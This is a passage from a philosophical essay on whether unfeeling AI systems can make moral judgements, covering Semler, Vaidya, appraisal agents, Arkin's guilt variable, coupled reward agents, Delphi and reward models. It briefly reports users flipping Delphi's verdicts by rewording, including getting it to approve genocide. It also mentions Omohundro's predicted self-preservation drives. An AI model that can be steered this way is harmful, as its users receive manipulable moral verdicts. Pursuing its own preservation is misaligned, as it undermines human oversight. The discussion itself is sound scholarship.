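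According to Semler, an agent that believes it is right to help a stranger, and wants to do what is right, acts for a moral reason when it helps. Véliz would deny that an unfeeling agent can want anything. Semler therefore needs to show that a desire can exist without being felt, and she gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Wanting the marker doesn't feel like anything to Thea. Even her underlying desire to share her knowledge seems to have no particular feel.

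But Thea would presumably be annoyed if the marker were dry, and pleased if her students understood her. So her desire may still involve a disposition to feel, which the machine lacks.

Semler's argument against defining desire through pleasure is too quick. She says that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. But a glass's breaking is also distinct from its fragility, and nothing could be fragile without being disposed to break. Her appeal to the popular account that defines desire by its role in producing action is stronger. However, the dispositional proposal is modelled on accounts of this kind, so she is not giving it independent support here.

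### Being moved to do the right thing

Véliz describes her position as Humean and applies Hume's argument about motivation to machines. She argues that an agent without sentiments would have no motive to act morally, even if it knew what to do.

Semler agrees that moral agents need to be motivated, but she argues that they don't have to feel their motivation, because requiring this would conflict with the widespread rejection of psychological egoism. In its hedonistic form, psychological egoism is the view that we do everything for our own pleasure. Most philosophers think people sometimes help others for the others' sake, or because it is right.

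Hume also thought that concern for others isn't about our own feelings. A woman who stops for an injured cyclist may act from distress at his injuries without aiming to relieve that distress. Semler's argument therefore counts against the idea that we help others in order to feel good ourselves, but not against Véliz's view, because Véliz can say that concern for others must be felt even if it isn't about our own feelings.

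Semler also suggests that an unfeeling agent could desire that other people do well. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. She accepts that something else would have to motivate it, as feelings motivate humans.

Véliz considers a similar suggestion from Steve Omohundro, who predicted that advanced AI systems would develop "drives" to improve and protect themselves. She thinks the word is misleading because a system can pursue a goal without finding it worthwhile. If a chess program were morally opposed to playing chess, she says, it could at least shut itself off in protest. But a moral zombie could do that too. Such conduct can't provide what she thinks the zombie lacks, although it would be good evidence of disapproval for anyone who identifies disapproval with dispositions.

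### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

A person could weigh reasons correctly by following a rulebook and have little idea why the rules are as they are. Semler therefore treats moral understanding as a further requirement, and takes her account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills. To understand why John was wrong to refuse Paul, someone would have to be able to:

- follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
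- explain it in her own words;
- work out from the facts that it was wrong, and do the same in similar cases;
- find the right explanation when told only that it was wrong, and do the same in similar cases.

Semler argues that these are abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations, and that none of them depends on felt experience. She doesn't think existing machines fully have them. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she concluded that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and only minimal moral competence.

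The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects to equating moral understanding with the ability to explain, since we sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to say why. She thinks emotional experience is important in showing us what makes an act wrong, but allows that people can reach the same understanding in other ways. Semler relies on this concession. She grants that an unfeeling agent might have a less rich understanding than ours, but denies that it would need the richer kind.

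In her example, Cillian understands disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to reason about it and to avoid being disloyal himself. This makes it plausible that moral agency requires less understanding than most adults have. But Cillian had certainly felt things before the betrayal, so the example leaves open whether someone who has never felt anything could understand enough to be a moral agent.

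### Accountability without feeling

Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would only be a show, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it. She also worries that if we blame algorithms, the people who designed and deployed them will escape blame. That is a good reason to assign responsibility carefully, but it has no bearing on what an algorithm understands. We can also blame a company and its managers for the same decision.

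One reply to Véliz, published in French, starts from groups such as universities, companies and states. We treat them as having intentions because this helps us make sense of what they do, and we blame them when they act badly. A company has no feelings of its own, so if it can be a moral agent, moral agency does not require feeling. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends a related view, that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions.

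A company's employees have feelings, however, and those feelings may be how the company comes to understand that its product is hurting people. So groups give some reason to think that an agent can be responsible without feeling anything itself, but not that moral agents could exist in a world without feelings. A machine that learned from human judgements is an intermediate case, because it contains nobody who feels but learned from people who do.

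### Does the zombie beg the question?

Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why, and offers the victim compensation. It lacks only the knowledge of what being harmed feels like, and she sees no reason why this should stop us from holding it responsible. Against Rodogno, she points out that a functional duplicate of a human would use moral concepts the way a human does.

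The appeal to zombies is fair if Rodogno claims that a being without emotions would apply the word "wrong" to different things than we do. If zombies are possible, that claim is false, because a zombie would apply the word exactly as we do. A sentimentalist could answer that a being may apply a word correctly without having the concept, but would then need to explain what having the concept adds.

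The zombie example does beg the question against sentimentalists who think that felt sentiments are part of moral judgement. When Semler says the zombie knows that it did wrong, she assumes that it can make moral judgements, which these sentimentalists deny. They would say that the zombie utters the right sentences and pays the compensation but has no thoughts about right or wrong. Véliz begs the question in the other direction, because her claim that zombies lack moral understanding assumes that understanding requires feeling. Semler acknowledges that her argument is not conclusive but says that she has shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

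Her zombie is also a poor model of the machine she has in mind, which works out other people's emotions by reasoning and has no emotional response of its own. A zombie is a functional duplicate of a human being, so it would have a state that plays the whole role of guilt without the feeling. After hurting someone, it would blush, lie awake and avoid the victim's eyes.

If we accept the zombie as a moral agent, we have some support for the view that an unfelt state can be a sentiment, but less for the view that an agent can manage with beliefs and reasoning alone. The machines people build will probably differ from us in how they work as well as in what they feel, and we can't use the zombie to decide how much the first difference matters.

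Functionalists who think that whatever plays the role of pain also hurts would reject the example, because they think a functional duplicate of a human being would not be a zombie.

### Anger as a judgement

Vaidya's view that anger is essentially a judgement offers a different way for machines to understand wrongness. His main argument comes from how people regulate their emotions.

Suppose someone has harmed Carlos. After practising breathing exercises for years, Carlos can slow his heart and quieten his feelings until he feels almost nothing, while keeping in mind that the person harmed him. Vaidya thinks Carlos is still angry. If a feeling or a bodily state were essential to anger, Carlos could not get rid of it and stay angry, so Vaidya concludes that neither is essential.

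An opponent might say that Carlos goes through a series of kinds of anger, each with its own feeling and bodily state. Vaidya replies that we would then have to recognise a new kind of anger whenever his heart slowed slightly, even if he noticed no change. But the opponent can avoid positing so many kinds by saying that Carlos's anger fades as the feeling does, leaving him with the belief that someone harmed him.

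Everyday speech supports the opponent's view. People say "I'm not angry any more, but what you did was wrong", and this sounds consistent. If anger consisted in judging the act wrong, the statement would be close to a contradiction. Carlos also has a feeling to regulate, which might return if he stopped his exercises, whereas an unfeeling machine has none.

Vaidya also has to deal with the opposite case, in which someone is frightened on a bridge she knows is safe. If fear is a judgement that something is dangerous, she seems to be contradicting herself. Vaidya says the person on the bridge may have the feelings that usually accompany fear without being afraid, though most people would probably say she was afraid.

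Vaidya also has to show that an unfeeling machine could make judgements. He relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, whether or not the person feels anything. Block's example is blindsight, in which people report that they can't see an object but can reach for it successfully when asked. Similarly, a self-driving car can represent a pedestrian as a probability and brake. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would have access consciousness, and so could judge and act on its judgements.

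Critics doubt that machines understand what they produce. Vaidya answers that understanding can be incomplete. Mary has never seen blue, but she understands the word well enough to tell us that the sky is blue. A machine might understand "harm" incompletely too, much as Semler suggests for pain.

Even if Vaidya is right about anger, his view leaves sentimentalists with the familiar problem of circularity. He quotes Martha Nussbaum's list of the beliefs that anger requires, and one of them, that it would be right to punish the person who did the damage, is already moral.

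Vaidya also accepts that feeling is essential to sympathy, empathy and compassion. His machine could therefore be angry with John but not sympathise with Paul. Hume would find this odd, because on his account we come to disapprove of John by sympathising with the people he affects.

### What an unfeeling moral agent would lack

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built AI systems that meet all the standard criteria for moral agency but have no felt experience. She argues that we should still require humans to make certain decisions, because the machines would differ from us in moral status and in affect (felt emotion).

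Her thesis discusses both differences. On moral status, she assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged. A machine without consciousness would then have obligations to us, but we would have none to it. It would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a human's rights, while we could destroy it, or punish it for something it had not done, without wronging it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) rejects that assumption, arguing that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it.

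A machine's lack of feelings limits the relationships we could have with it. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, their relationship is not authentic, however well Bert behaves. Semler thinks the same is true when people fall in love with AI companions. Their love may be sincere and may do them good, but the companion does not love them back.

A lack of feeling also affects how we hold wrongdoers responsible. When a company spills oil into the sea, we can fine it and make it change its safety procedures. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something like guilt, because it can accept responsibility, turn anger on itself, compensate the victims and reform. Semler agrees that this covers everything guilt does. But she thinks we sometimes also want somebody to feel bad, which neither the company as a group nor an unfeeling machine can do.

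How much this matters depends on the job. Semler would usually have no preference between a human mechanic and an artificial one if both were moral agents, because a customer mainly needs a working car and fair treatment. Soldiers, however, need a commander who shares their situation and feels the weight of sending them into danger. A patient might accept an artificial doctor for a single screening but want a human for years of treatment.

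Semler would never accept an artificial juror. One of her reasons is that convicting a defendant partly consists in blaming him, and an unfeeling juror could not fully take part in that. A rationalist can agree and still hold that the juror knows the defendant did wrong. A sentimentalist has more trouble separating blame from the judgment that someone did wrong, because on many sentimentalist views that judgment already involves something like blame. If blame has to be felt, a sentimentalist of this kind has reason to doubt that the juror thinks the defendant did anything wrong.

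## Building approval into machines

Semler's unfeeling moral agent is imaginary, but engineers have been trying to build ethical machines for decades. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 such machines in their survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). Some designers work top-down and program an ethical theory into the machine. Others work bottom-up and let it learn, and some combine the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues also classified each machine by the ethical theory it follows and asked the designers to check the result. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, mostly small ones.

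A sentimentalist would sort the machines differently, by whether they have an internal state that functions as approval or disapproval. In the hand-built designs, a person decides what triggers such a state and what it leads to. Newer systems learn from large numbers of human judgments instead.

### Reproach as a response to a broken standard

Many hand-built designs start from a theory of emotion that Ortony, Clore and Collins first published in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). The theory explains emotions by appraisal, meaning the way a person evaluates a situation. We evaluate events by our goals, actions by our standards, and objects by our tastes. Reproach is our negative reaction to someone else's action that violates our standards.

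A programmer can turn this into a rule. The program identifies who acted and compares the act with a stored list of standards. If the act breaks one, the program calculates how strong the reaction should be, for example from how blameworthy and unexpected the act was. If that strength passes a threshold, the program enters a state labelled "reproach", which can then affect its output and actions.

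The rule handles Moving House well. If one of the standards is to return favours, John's refusal triggers reproach in an onlooker. The refusal also frustrates one of Paul's goals, and in this theory anger is reproach combined with distress at the outcome. If Paul never helped John, Paul is distressed but John has broken no standard, so nobody reproaches him. If Paul is too good-natured to mind, his distress disappears and the onlooker's reproach remains. These are the two variations that were hard to handle by adding up gains and losses.

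However, the rule produces these verdicts only because someone has already listed the right standard. Ortony and colleagues also say that standards are often moral but need not be, so a program with strict musical standards could reproach people for enjoying Wagner. The theory therefore doesn't explain what makes disapproval moral.

Ortony and colleagues distinguished emotions by appraisals rather than bodily feelings because bodily feelings are a poor guide to which emotion someone has. An uncomfortable warmth might distinguish intense anger from intense fear, but it may also occur in embarrassment and is probably absent in mild irritation. Blaming someone for harming us, however, is always a different thought from expecting something bad to happen. They wanted a theory precise enough to compute with, but they still describe fear as a negative feeling about an undesirable event one foresees.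 Their theory can be used to identify which emotion a person has, given that she has one, but a program may follow its rules without having any emotion.

In *There and Back Again*, a chapter of the second edition (2022), the computer scientists Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella trace the theory's influence on computing. In a 2013 design by Damiano, Lesmo and a colleague in Turin, the agent compares its plans partly by the emotions it expects them to bring. Acting on its values brings pride, and violating them brings shame and self-reproach. If John were such an agent and valued returning favours, the shame he expected would count against staying at home to watch television, though a strong enough wish to watch it could still outweigh the shame.

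### A robot with a guilt variable

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave guilt a more direct effect on action. He and Patrick Ulam described the design in *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), using simulated military aircraft. The robot has a number, V, that stands for its guilt. Before an attack, it estimates the harm to civilians and their property. Afterwards it compares the estimate with what happened. In simplified form, the rule is:

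V after = V before + g

Here g is zero if the attack did no more harm than expected, and otherwise rises with the excess harm. V never falls during a mission. Once it passes a fixed maximum, the robot is no longer permitted any lethal action, although it can carry on with other tasks. Arkin and Ulam also grouped weapons by destructive power, so that the robot could lose access to the most destructive ones first.

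Suppose the maximum for V is 10 (the numbers are invented). The robot attacks a target, expecting to harm no civilians, but injures two, so the rule adds 6 to V. A second misjudged attack adds 5. V is now 11, above the maximum, so the robot may not fire again.

This state resembles guilt in that it follows harm the robot did and makes the robot hold back. But human guilt also leads people to apologise, make amends and blame themselves, and it depends on whether they were at fault. The robot's number rises just as much if the civilians ran into the street at the last moment. Holding back after harm is not enough for guilt, since a fuse also cuts the power after too much current. The variable may still be a good safety device, as a fuse is.

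V also concerns only the robot's own actions. If another robot bombed a village, V would not change.

### Putting another's situation into the reward

Other designers have tried to make agents take account of others by changing the goals they learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent estimates the future reward from each action in each situation.

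Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added an estimate of how things look from another's position. After each move, the program constructs an imaginary scene in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and uses the agent's own experience to estimate how much reward it could expect there. It then trains the agent towards a weighted average:

combined value = β × value in my place + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

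The weight β measures selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at 0 it considers only the other.

In one test, a robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the grid for good. The selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also made it easier for them to survive because the cat was the only danger. The less selfish robots learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

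In a second test, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5, when the robot gave both parties the same weight. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

This is closer to Smith's sympathy than to Hume's, because the robot imagines itself in the other's situation and ignores the other's mood. But it keeps all its own preferences when it does so. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from being plugged into a wall, but a cat would not. They also had to program the swap by hand and give the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight.

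Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents that are closer to Hume's account. Their agents are homeostatic, which means they try to keep an internal quantity, here energy, near a healthy level. Each agent has a "drive", D, which grows as its energy moves away from that level. The reward at each step is proportional to how far the drive has fallen:

reward = k × (D before − D after)

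In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who can do nothing but wait. Each has either high or low energy. An agent that does not eat has a 10% chance at each step of dropping from high to low. Yoshida and Man compared an agent that knew nothing of its partner's energy, one that could observe it, one whose own drive included its partner's, and one with both abilities. For the last two, the drive was:

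D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The formula they used for drive gives about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Suppose the agent is well fed, its partner is hungry, and k is 1. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive by about 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, is added to the agent's reward. Passing also gives the agent a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average. The net gain from passing is therefore about 1.18 at that step. Without the coupling, passing only lowers the agent's reward, so the agent does better to eat. If both are hungry, eating adds 2.94 to the agent's reward and passing adds 1.47, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would feed itself first.

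The trained agents behaved as this suggests. Those that could only observe their partners rarely passed food and did no better than those that had no information about them. The coupled agents passed food often and kept both agents functioning. Coupled agents that could also observe their partners were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

In a further experiment, the agents could not read each other's energy directly. Each agent's energy produced an outward "expression" by a rule that was the same for both. The agent with access to food learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner. In a version where this agent also had to carry food along a corridor, both agents survived for an average of 342 steps when it only observed its partner's decoded state, 2,147 when it was only coupled to that state, and 2,812 with both.

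Like Hume's sympathy, this process uses the outward signs of one agent's state to produce a state in another, and it relies on the two agents being alike. These similarities do not establish whether the second agent's state is anything like a passion.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison in April with a much simpler controller that plans ahead but does not learn. Its simplicity made it possible to find exactly where the behaviour changes. In a one-step task, the agent switched from eating to passing when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91. Passing left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Cutting the coupling, or feeding in a false reading of the partner's energy, stopped the helping.

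Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue, though. In a longer task, even a weight of 0.25 was enough when energy ran down slowly, but when it ran down faster, the agent didn't help at any weight Sanyal tried.

These results are weak evidence for Hume's claim that belief alone does not move us. The uncoupled agents had no goal except their own energy, so we would expect information about another agent's energy to make no difference. Sanyal says as much, and does not conclude that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system. Semler's imagined agent, whose goal is to do what is right, could use the same information without any coupling.

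*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses the coupling result to support a wider theory of care, in which an agent comes to care for others by extending the boundaries of the self it maintains. This may be a fair model of concern, but disapproval requires more, since a coupled agent would respond the same way whether a landslide or a theft had left its partner hungry.

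### A robot that takes sides

A robot that disapproved of the thief would have to work out who caused the harm. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that would do this. In the paper's central example, the robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. The robot should recognise the pain, see who caused it, enter a state such as anger or compassion, and then reproach the attacker or get in the way.

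They would begin with the robot's body. It has simulated hormones and internal variables that it must keep within limits, so some things are good or bad for it before it learns anything about morality. It would then develop among people, somewhat as a child does, and learn from their reactions. It would also need to understand causes, predict the results of actions, and infer what others are trying to do.

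Their model of emotion has four basic quantities. Hope and relief count as positive, and fear and frustration as negative. The robot's overall reaction to an event is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If it expected praise worth 3 and received praise worth 1, its reaction is −2, which is a kind of disappointment. The robot can also learn from events that don't involve it. When it sees the attack, it can lower the value it gives to hitting in general and to the attacker, whom it will treat with more suspicion next time.

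The second adjustment resembles Hume's view that we judge character rather than single acts. But Balkenius and colleagues admit that the robot might also come to evaluate the victim more negatively for being hit. More experience would not obviously correct this, since the robot's evaluation of people who are often victims would keep getting worse.

They hope that such robots could feel guilt, shame and pride. Yet they explain shame as the expectation of social punishment and pride as the expectation of praise. A thief who fears being caught can expect punishment without thinking he has done wrong. Shame of this kind would help a robot fit in, but it would disappear once the robot was sure nobody was watching. The proposal is also only an outline, not a working machine.

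### Delphi

By 2021, language models had made it practical to learn moral verdicts directly from text. The best-known attempt was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained the model on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. A user could type in an act and receive a short verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

Human raters accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers to the test questions, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model with no special training for the task. Delphi could also adjust its answers to circumstances to some extent, classifying helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

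When the researchers put Delphi online, users soon found that some of its answers ranked people by race or sex, and that rewording a question could reverse its verdict. It approved of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The added words probably resembled descriptions of kind acts in its training data. If a person condemned genocide but dropped the objection on hearing those words, we would doubt that she had ever objected to it.

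Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). One of their concerns was that a model trained on some annotators' opinions will seem to be telling users what is right. Jiang and colleagues published a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They acknowledge Delphi's biases and limited awareness of other cultures, suggest combining learned verdicts with explicit moral principles, and describe using Delphi as a component in other AI systems.

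### Reward models

Delphi learned verdicts on described acts. Developers of chatbots more often collect comparisons: a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model is a program that learns from many such choices to give each reply a score. The usual way to connect scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

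Suppose someone asks a chatbot about John's refusal. Reply A says that John treated Paul badly, and reply B says that John was free to do as he liked. If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives about an 82% chance that a person prefers A. If the person does choose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she chooses B, training moves them closer together, and by a larger amount, because the model had given B only about an 18% chance.

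The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 82%. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Two appalling replies can differ by 1.5 just as two good ones can, so the formula doesn't show whether people approve of the higher-scoring reply or merely dislike it less.

Raters also score replies rather than John himself. A rater may prefer A because it is kinder to Paul, or because it is shorter. The model must combine these preferences into one quantity unless its developers collect separate scores for kindness and length.

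In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model's scores then serve as the reward for training the chatbot. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), with comparisons from about 40 contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. About 70% of the time, the reward model correctly predicted the choices of people whose judgements were not in its training data, which is nearly as well as another contractor might have done.

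Developers have since changed almost every part of this. Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022) replaces many of the human comparisons with comparisons made by an AI model that follows written principles. Direct preference optimisation (2023) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In deliberative alignment (2024), OpenAI taught models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about the rules before answering. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) in mathematics and programming by checking whether answers were correct, but still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Moral rationalists may welcome the methods that replace raters' reactions with written principles, although people still have to write the principles.

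### Predicting approval and approving

A con artist may be very good at predicting what other people will find outrageous, since he has to avoid being caught. But he can do this without disapproving of anything himself.

Delphi seems to be in the same position, apart from the dishonesty. Its training rewarded it for matching people's answers, and it did nothing except give verdicts, so it had no other behavior for them to affect. A functionalist looking for what a verdict causes would find only a line of text.

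The difference between predicting and disapproving shows most clearly when other people disagree. If a forecaster predicts that people will condemn John and they don't, her forecast was wrong and she should revise it. Someone who disapproves of John and learns that most people side with him hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and she may reconsider or argue with them. So we can ask what a machine would do if it learned that the majority had changed its mind. A machine that only predicts people's reactions would change its verdict at once, whatever their reasons.

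This test suits the dispositional proposal because it does not mention feelings. It is imperfect, since a predictor relying on out-of-date training data would also stick to its verdict. We would also want the machine to respond to reasons, for example by withdrawing its criticism on learning that John was ill but not on learning that he is popular.

A reward model fails the test too, since it is built only to match people's choices. But its scores shape another system, such as a chatbot, much as a parent's frown shapes a child. If training gives the chatbot a settled tendency to criticise people who exploit their friends, refuse to help such people, and defend that refusal in argument, then it has a better claim to disapprove of them than the reward model does. But the chatbot might have learned only which sentences score well, and we may not be able to tell from its answers alone. Researchers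 have therefore begun to look for representations of emotion inside trained models.

### How the designs compare with Hume's account

None of these designs covers every step in Hume's account: sympathy, the judgement of character, the general point of view, and a distinctive sentiment.

| Design | What it implements | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal agents | Blame directed at a person for an act | Sympathy; any source of standards besides the designer |
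| Arkin's guilt variable | Restraint after doing harm | Sympathy; judging others; character |
| Empathic Q-learning | Equal weight for self and other, when β is 0.5 | The other's actual feelings; judging character |
| Coupled homeostatic agents | Inferring another's state from its signs and coming to share it | Judging character; correcting for closeness |
| The robot proposed by Balkenius and colleagues | A version of sympathy; a lasting view of the attacker; reproach | Correcting for its own position |
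| Delphi | Verdicts learned from people with no stake in the case | Sympathy; any effect of the verdict on its own conduct |
| Reward models | Scores pooled from many judges | Sympathy; judging character; conduct of their own |

The hand-built designs include several of the early steps, but mostly leave out the correction for partiality. Equal weighting in empathic Q-learning comes closest, but the designer sets the weight and the robot doesn't detect its own partiality.

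The learned systems skip the early steps and are trained on something like the corrected verdict. The people who judged cases for Delphi had nothing to gain from the answers, so they were already in roughly the position that John's friend has to work to reach. But pooling their verdicts removes only the biases that differ from person to person, not the prejudices they all share.

A designer might be able to combine the two approaches, for example by giving a coupled agent a learned model of which acts people blame. A critic could still say that the agent lacks the distinctive sentiment. A defender of the dispositional proposal would reply that nothing more is needed once the parts are connected in the right way.

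### A microscope or a weather forecast

What we should want from such a machine depends partly on what we think morality is. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare two views. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or feels. They can hope to build a "moral microscope" that detects those facts, including some we have missed. It might be free of our tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims rises.

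For an antirealist, there are no moral facts independent of us for a machine to detect. Frank and Klincewicz quote Hume's image of gilding or staining the world with our sentiments. An antirealist can build only a machine that does what we do when we make moral judgments, or one that simulates it. Frank and Klincewicz compare the simulation to a weather forecasting model. A realist can build the simulation too, since human psychology can be imitated on either view.

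The moral microscope has a practical problem even if moral realism is true. We can check an ordinary microscope's results by other means, but if a moral microscope indicated that John did nothing wrong, we could only compare that result with our other moral convictions. If the two conflicted, it is hard to see what could justify trusting the machine over our own careful judgement.

Frank and Klincewicz say they are simplifying, and some sentimentalists do fall between the two camps. If dispositionalists about value are right, there is a fact for an instrument to detect, although it is a fact about people. A much better Delphi could detect it without disapproving of anything.

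An expressivist would not accept this, because a machine that reports other people's disapproval hasn't yet expressed any of its own.

Frank and Klincewicz also consider which theory of moral judgement would be easiest to build. They suggest treating moral judgements as beliefs that need not motivate, because nobody is sure what motivation would be in a machine. Sentimentalists who deny that unfeeling machines can make moral judgements tend to hold that such judgements are not beliefs and must motivate, so they would not count a machine built this way as a moral judge. Frank and Klincewicz concede that ease of implementation is no reason to think a theory true.

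### From "is" to "ought"

Hume also supplied an argument that seems to count against every system trained on human verdicts. In section 3.1.1 of the *Treatise*, he complains that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second can follow from the first. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, applies this to machines that learn morality by collecting data. He argues that data are facts and no "ought" follows from facts alone, so these machines' apparent moral judgements have no proper basis.

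For example, a machine might learn that 90% of people condemn John's refusal, but they could be wrong, so it does not follow that John ought to have helped. Boyles adds that merely adapting a machine to the customs around it confuses what people do with what they should do. Choosing an ethical theory does not solve the problem, since there must be some reason to prefer one theory to another. Decisions about whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them also need reasons, because each is a value judgement.

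Boyles is right that a list of facts about human opinion does not justify a moral conclusion. He earlier made a similar argument against machines with programmed principles, so on his view the problem applies to both approaches.

A sentimentalist can answer that Hume never thought people got from "is" to "ought" by inference either. We learn the facts about John and Paul, then respond with a sentiment that the facts don't logically require. Human children also learn about morality from what they see and hear, and we still count their later judgements as genuine. Something non-cognitive has to come between the facts and the judgement, and Hume's argument doesn't settle whether a machine could have it.

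Training also changes how a chatbot tends to respond without requiring it to make an inference. A chatbot can learn to be kind from a million comparisons without having to reason that people prefer kind replies and that it therefore ought to be kind. Similarly, a scolding may change a child's tendencies without giving the child a new premise. If a sentiment can be a disposition, training could in principle produce a sentiment.

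Boyles could reply that children begin with feelings that upbringing then directs, while the machine begins with none. This objection is reasonable, but it repeats the original argument about feeling, and the gap between "is" and "ought" adds nothing to it.

Boyles also infers too quickly that an unjustified judgement is not a real moral judgement. Someone who condemns left-handed people because her grandfather did has no good grounds for doing so, but she is still making a moral judgement.

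### An artificial impartial spectator

A machine may help people make moral judgments without making them itself. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes using AI to help us see our conduct as an impartial spectator would, as Smith recommended. Smith's spectator is part of our own mind, so it knows only what we know and tends to share our society's prejudices. An AI system could draw on a much wider range of lives and circumstances. Before refusing Paul, John could ask it how the refusal would look to someone with no stake in it.

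Tomczak lists three standard criticisms of Smith: the spectator inherits its society's biases, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and we can't tell whether its advice is justified. He thinks AI might help with the first two, but warns that a system that learned only from our society would repeat our prejudices and might strengthen them. He adds that if the machine's judgment differed from our inner spectator's, we might have no way to tell which was right. He would therefore use AI as a second opinion and leave the responsibility with us.

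Tomczak also accepts that following rules isn't enough for a spectator, because true sympathy requires understanding emotions. This would be a serious problem if the machine had to replace Smith's spectator, but to help John as an adviser, it only has to predict accurately what an impartial person would resent. John can then imagine Paul's position for himself and feel ashamed, or not. The adviser must still be impartial, because a chatbot that tends to side with whoever is asking would tell John that it's fine to enjoy his television.

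## What behaviour and internal states can show

Suppose a chatbot criticises John for refusing to help Paul. To find out whether it disapproves of him, we could watch its other behaviour or look inside it for a state that produces the criticism. Philosophers argued about the first method long before the second became practical.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made a well-known case for judging by conduct in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They proposed three criteria for agency, none of which mentions a mind:

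- Interactivity: the agent and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change.
- Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which the agent responds.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent that meets these criteria as a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, one of which kills a patient while the other cures her. We can evaluate both actions without knowing which agent is human, and Floridi and Sanders see no reason to withdraw the evaluation when we learn that one agent is a program.

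In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders distinguish being accountable from being responsible. A rescue dog finds people buried in rubble, but for the dog the search is a game, so it isn't responsible for saving anyone. It is still accountable as a source of good, and we can reward, retrain or retire it. In the same way, we can correct or delete a harmful program without asking what it meant to do.

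Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that moral agents must intend what they do, and that computers have no intentions of their own. Another objection is that Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on the level of abstraction, meaning the features of a thing that an observer chooses to consider. One of their examples is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that plays noughts and crosses. An observer who sees only its moves will find that it learns, but one who also sees the procedure for adding and removing beads will find a fixed rule, so at that level the machine isn't adaptable. This may be acceptable for agency, but whether a machine disapproves of John shouldn't depend on which of its features an observer considers.

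Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, a thing can do good or evil without thinking anything right or wrong. The rescue dog does.

### The appearance of emotion

In 2010, Mark Coeckelbergh started from a premise closer to sentimentalism, that morality depends on emotions. On this view, morality seems to exclude robots, which have no feelings, and it isn't clear how we could ever establish that a robot had any. A robot that merely followed rules would resemble a psychopath and might be dangerous. But he suggested that robots could learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral, and that this appearance might be enough.

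His reason is that we rely on appearances with people too. When a colleague apologises, we go by her face, her words and what she does next, because we can't inspect her remorse. If we demanded proof of feeling from a robot, we would be holding it to a standard that no human has to meet.

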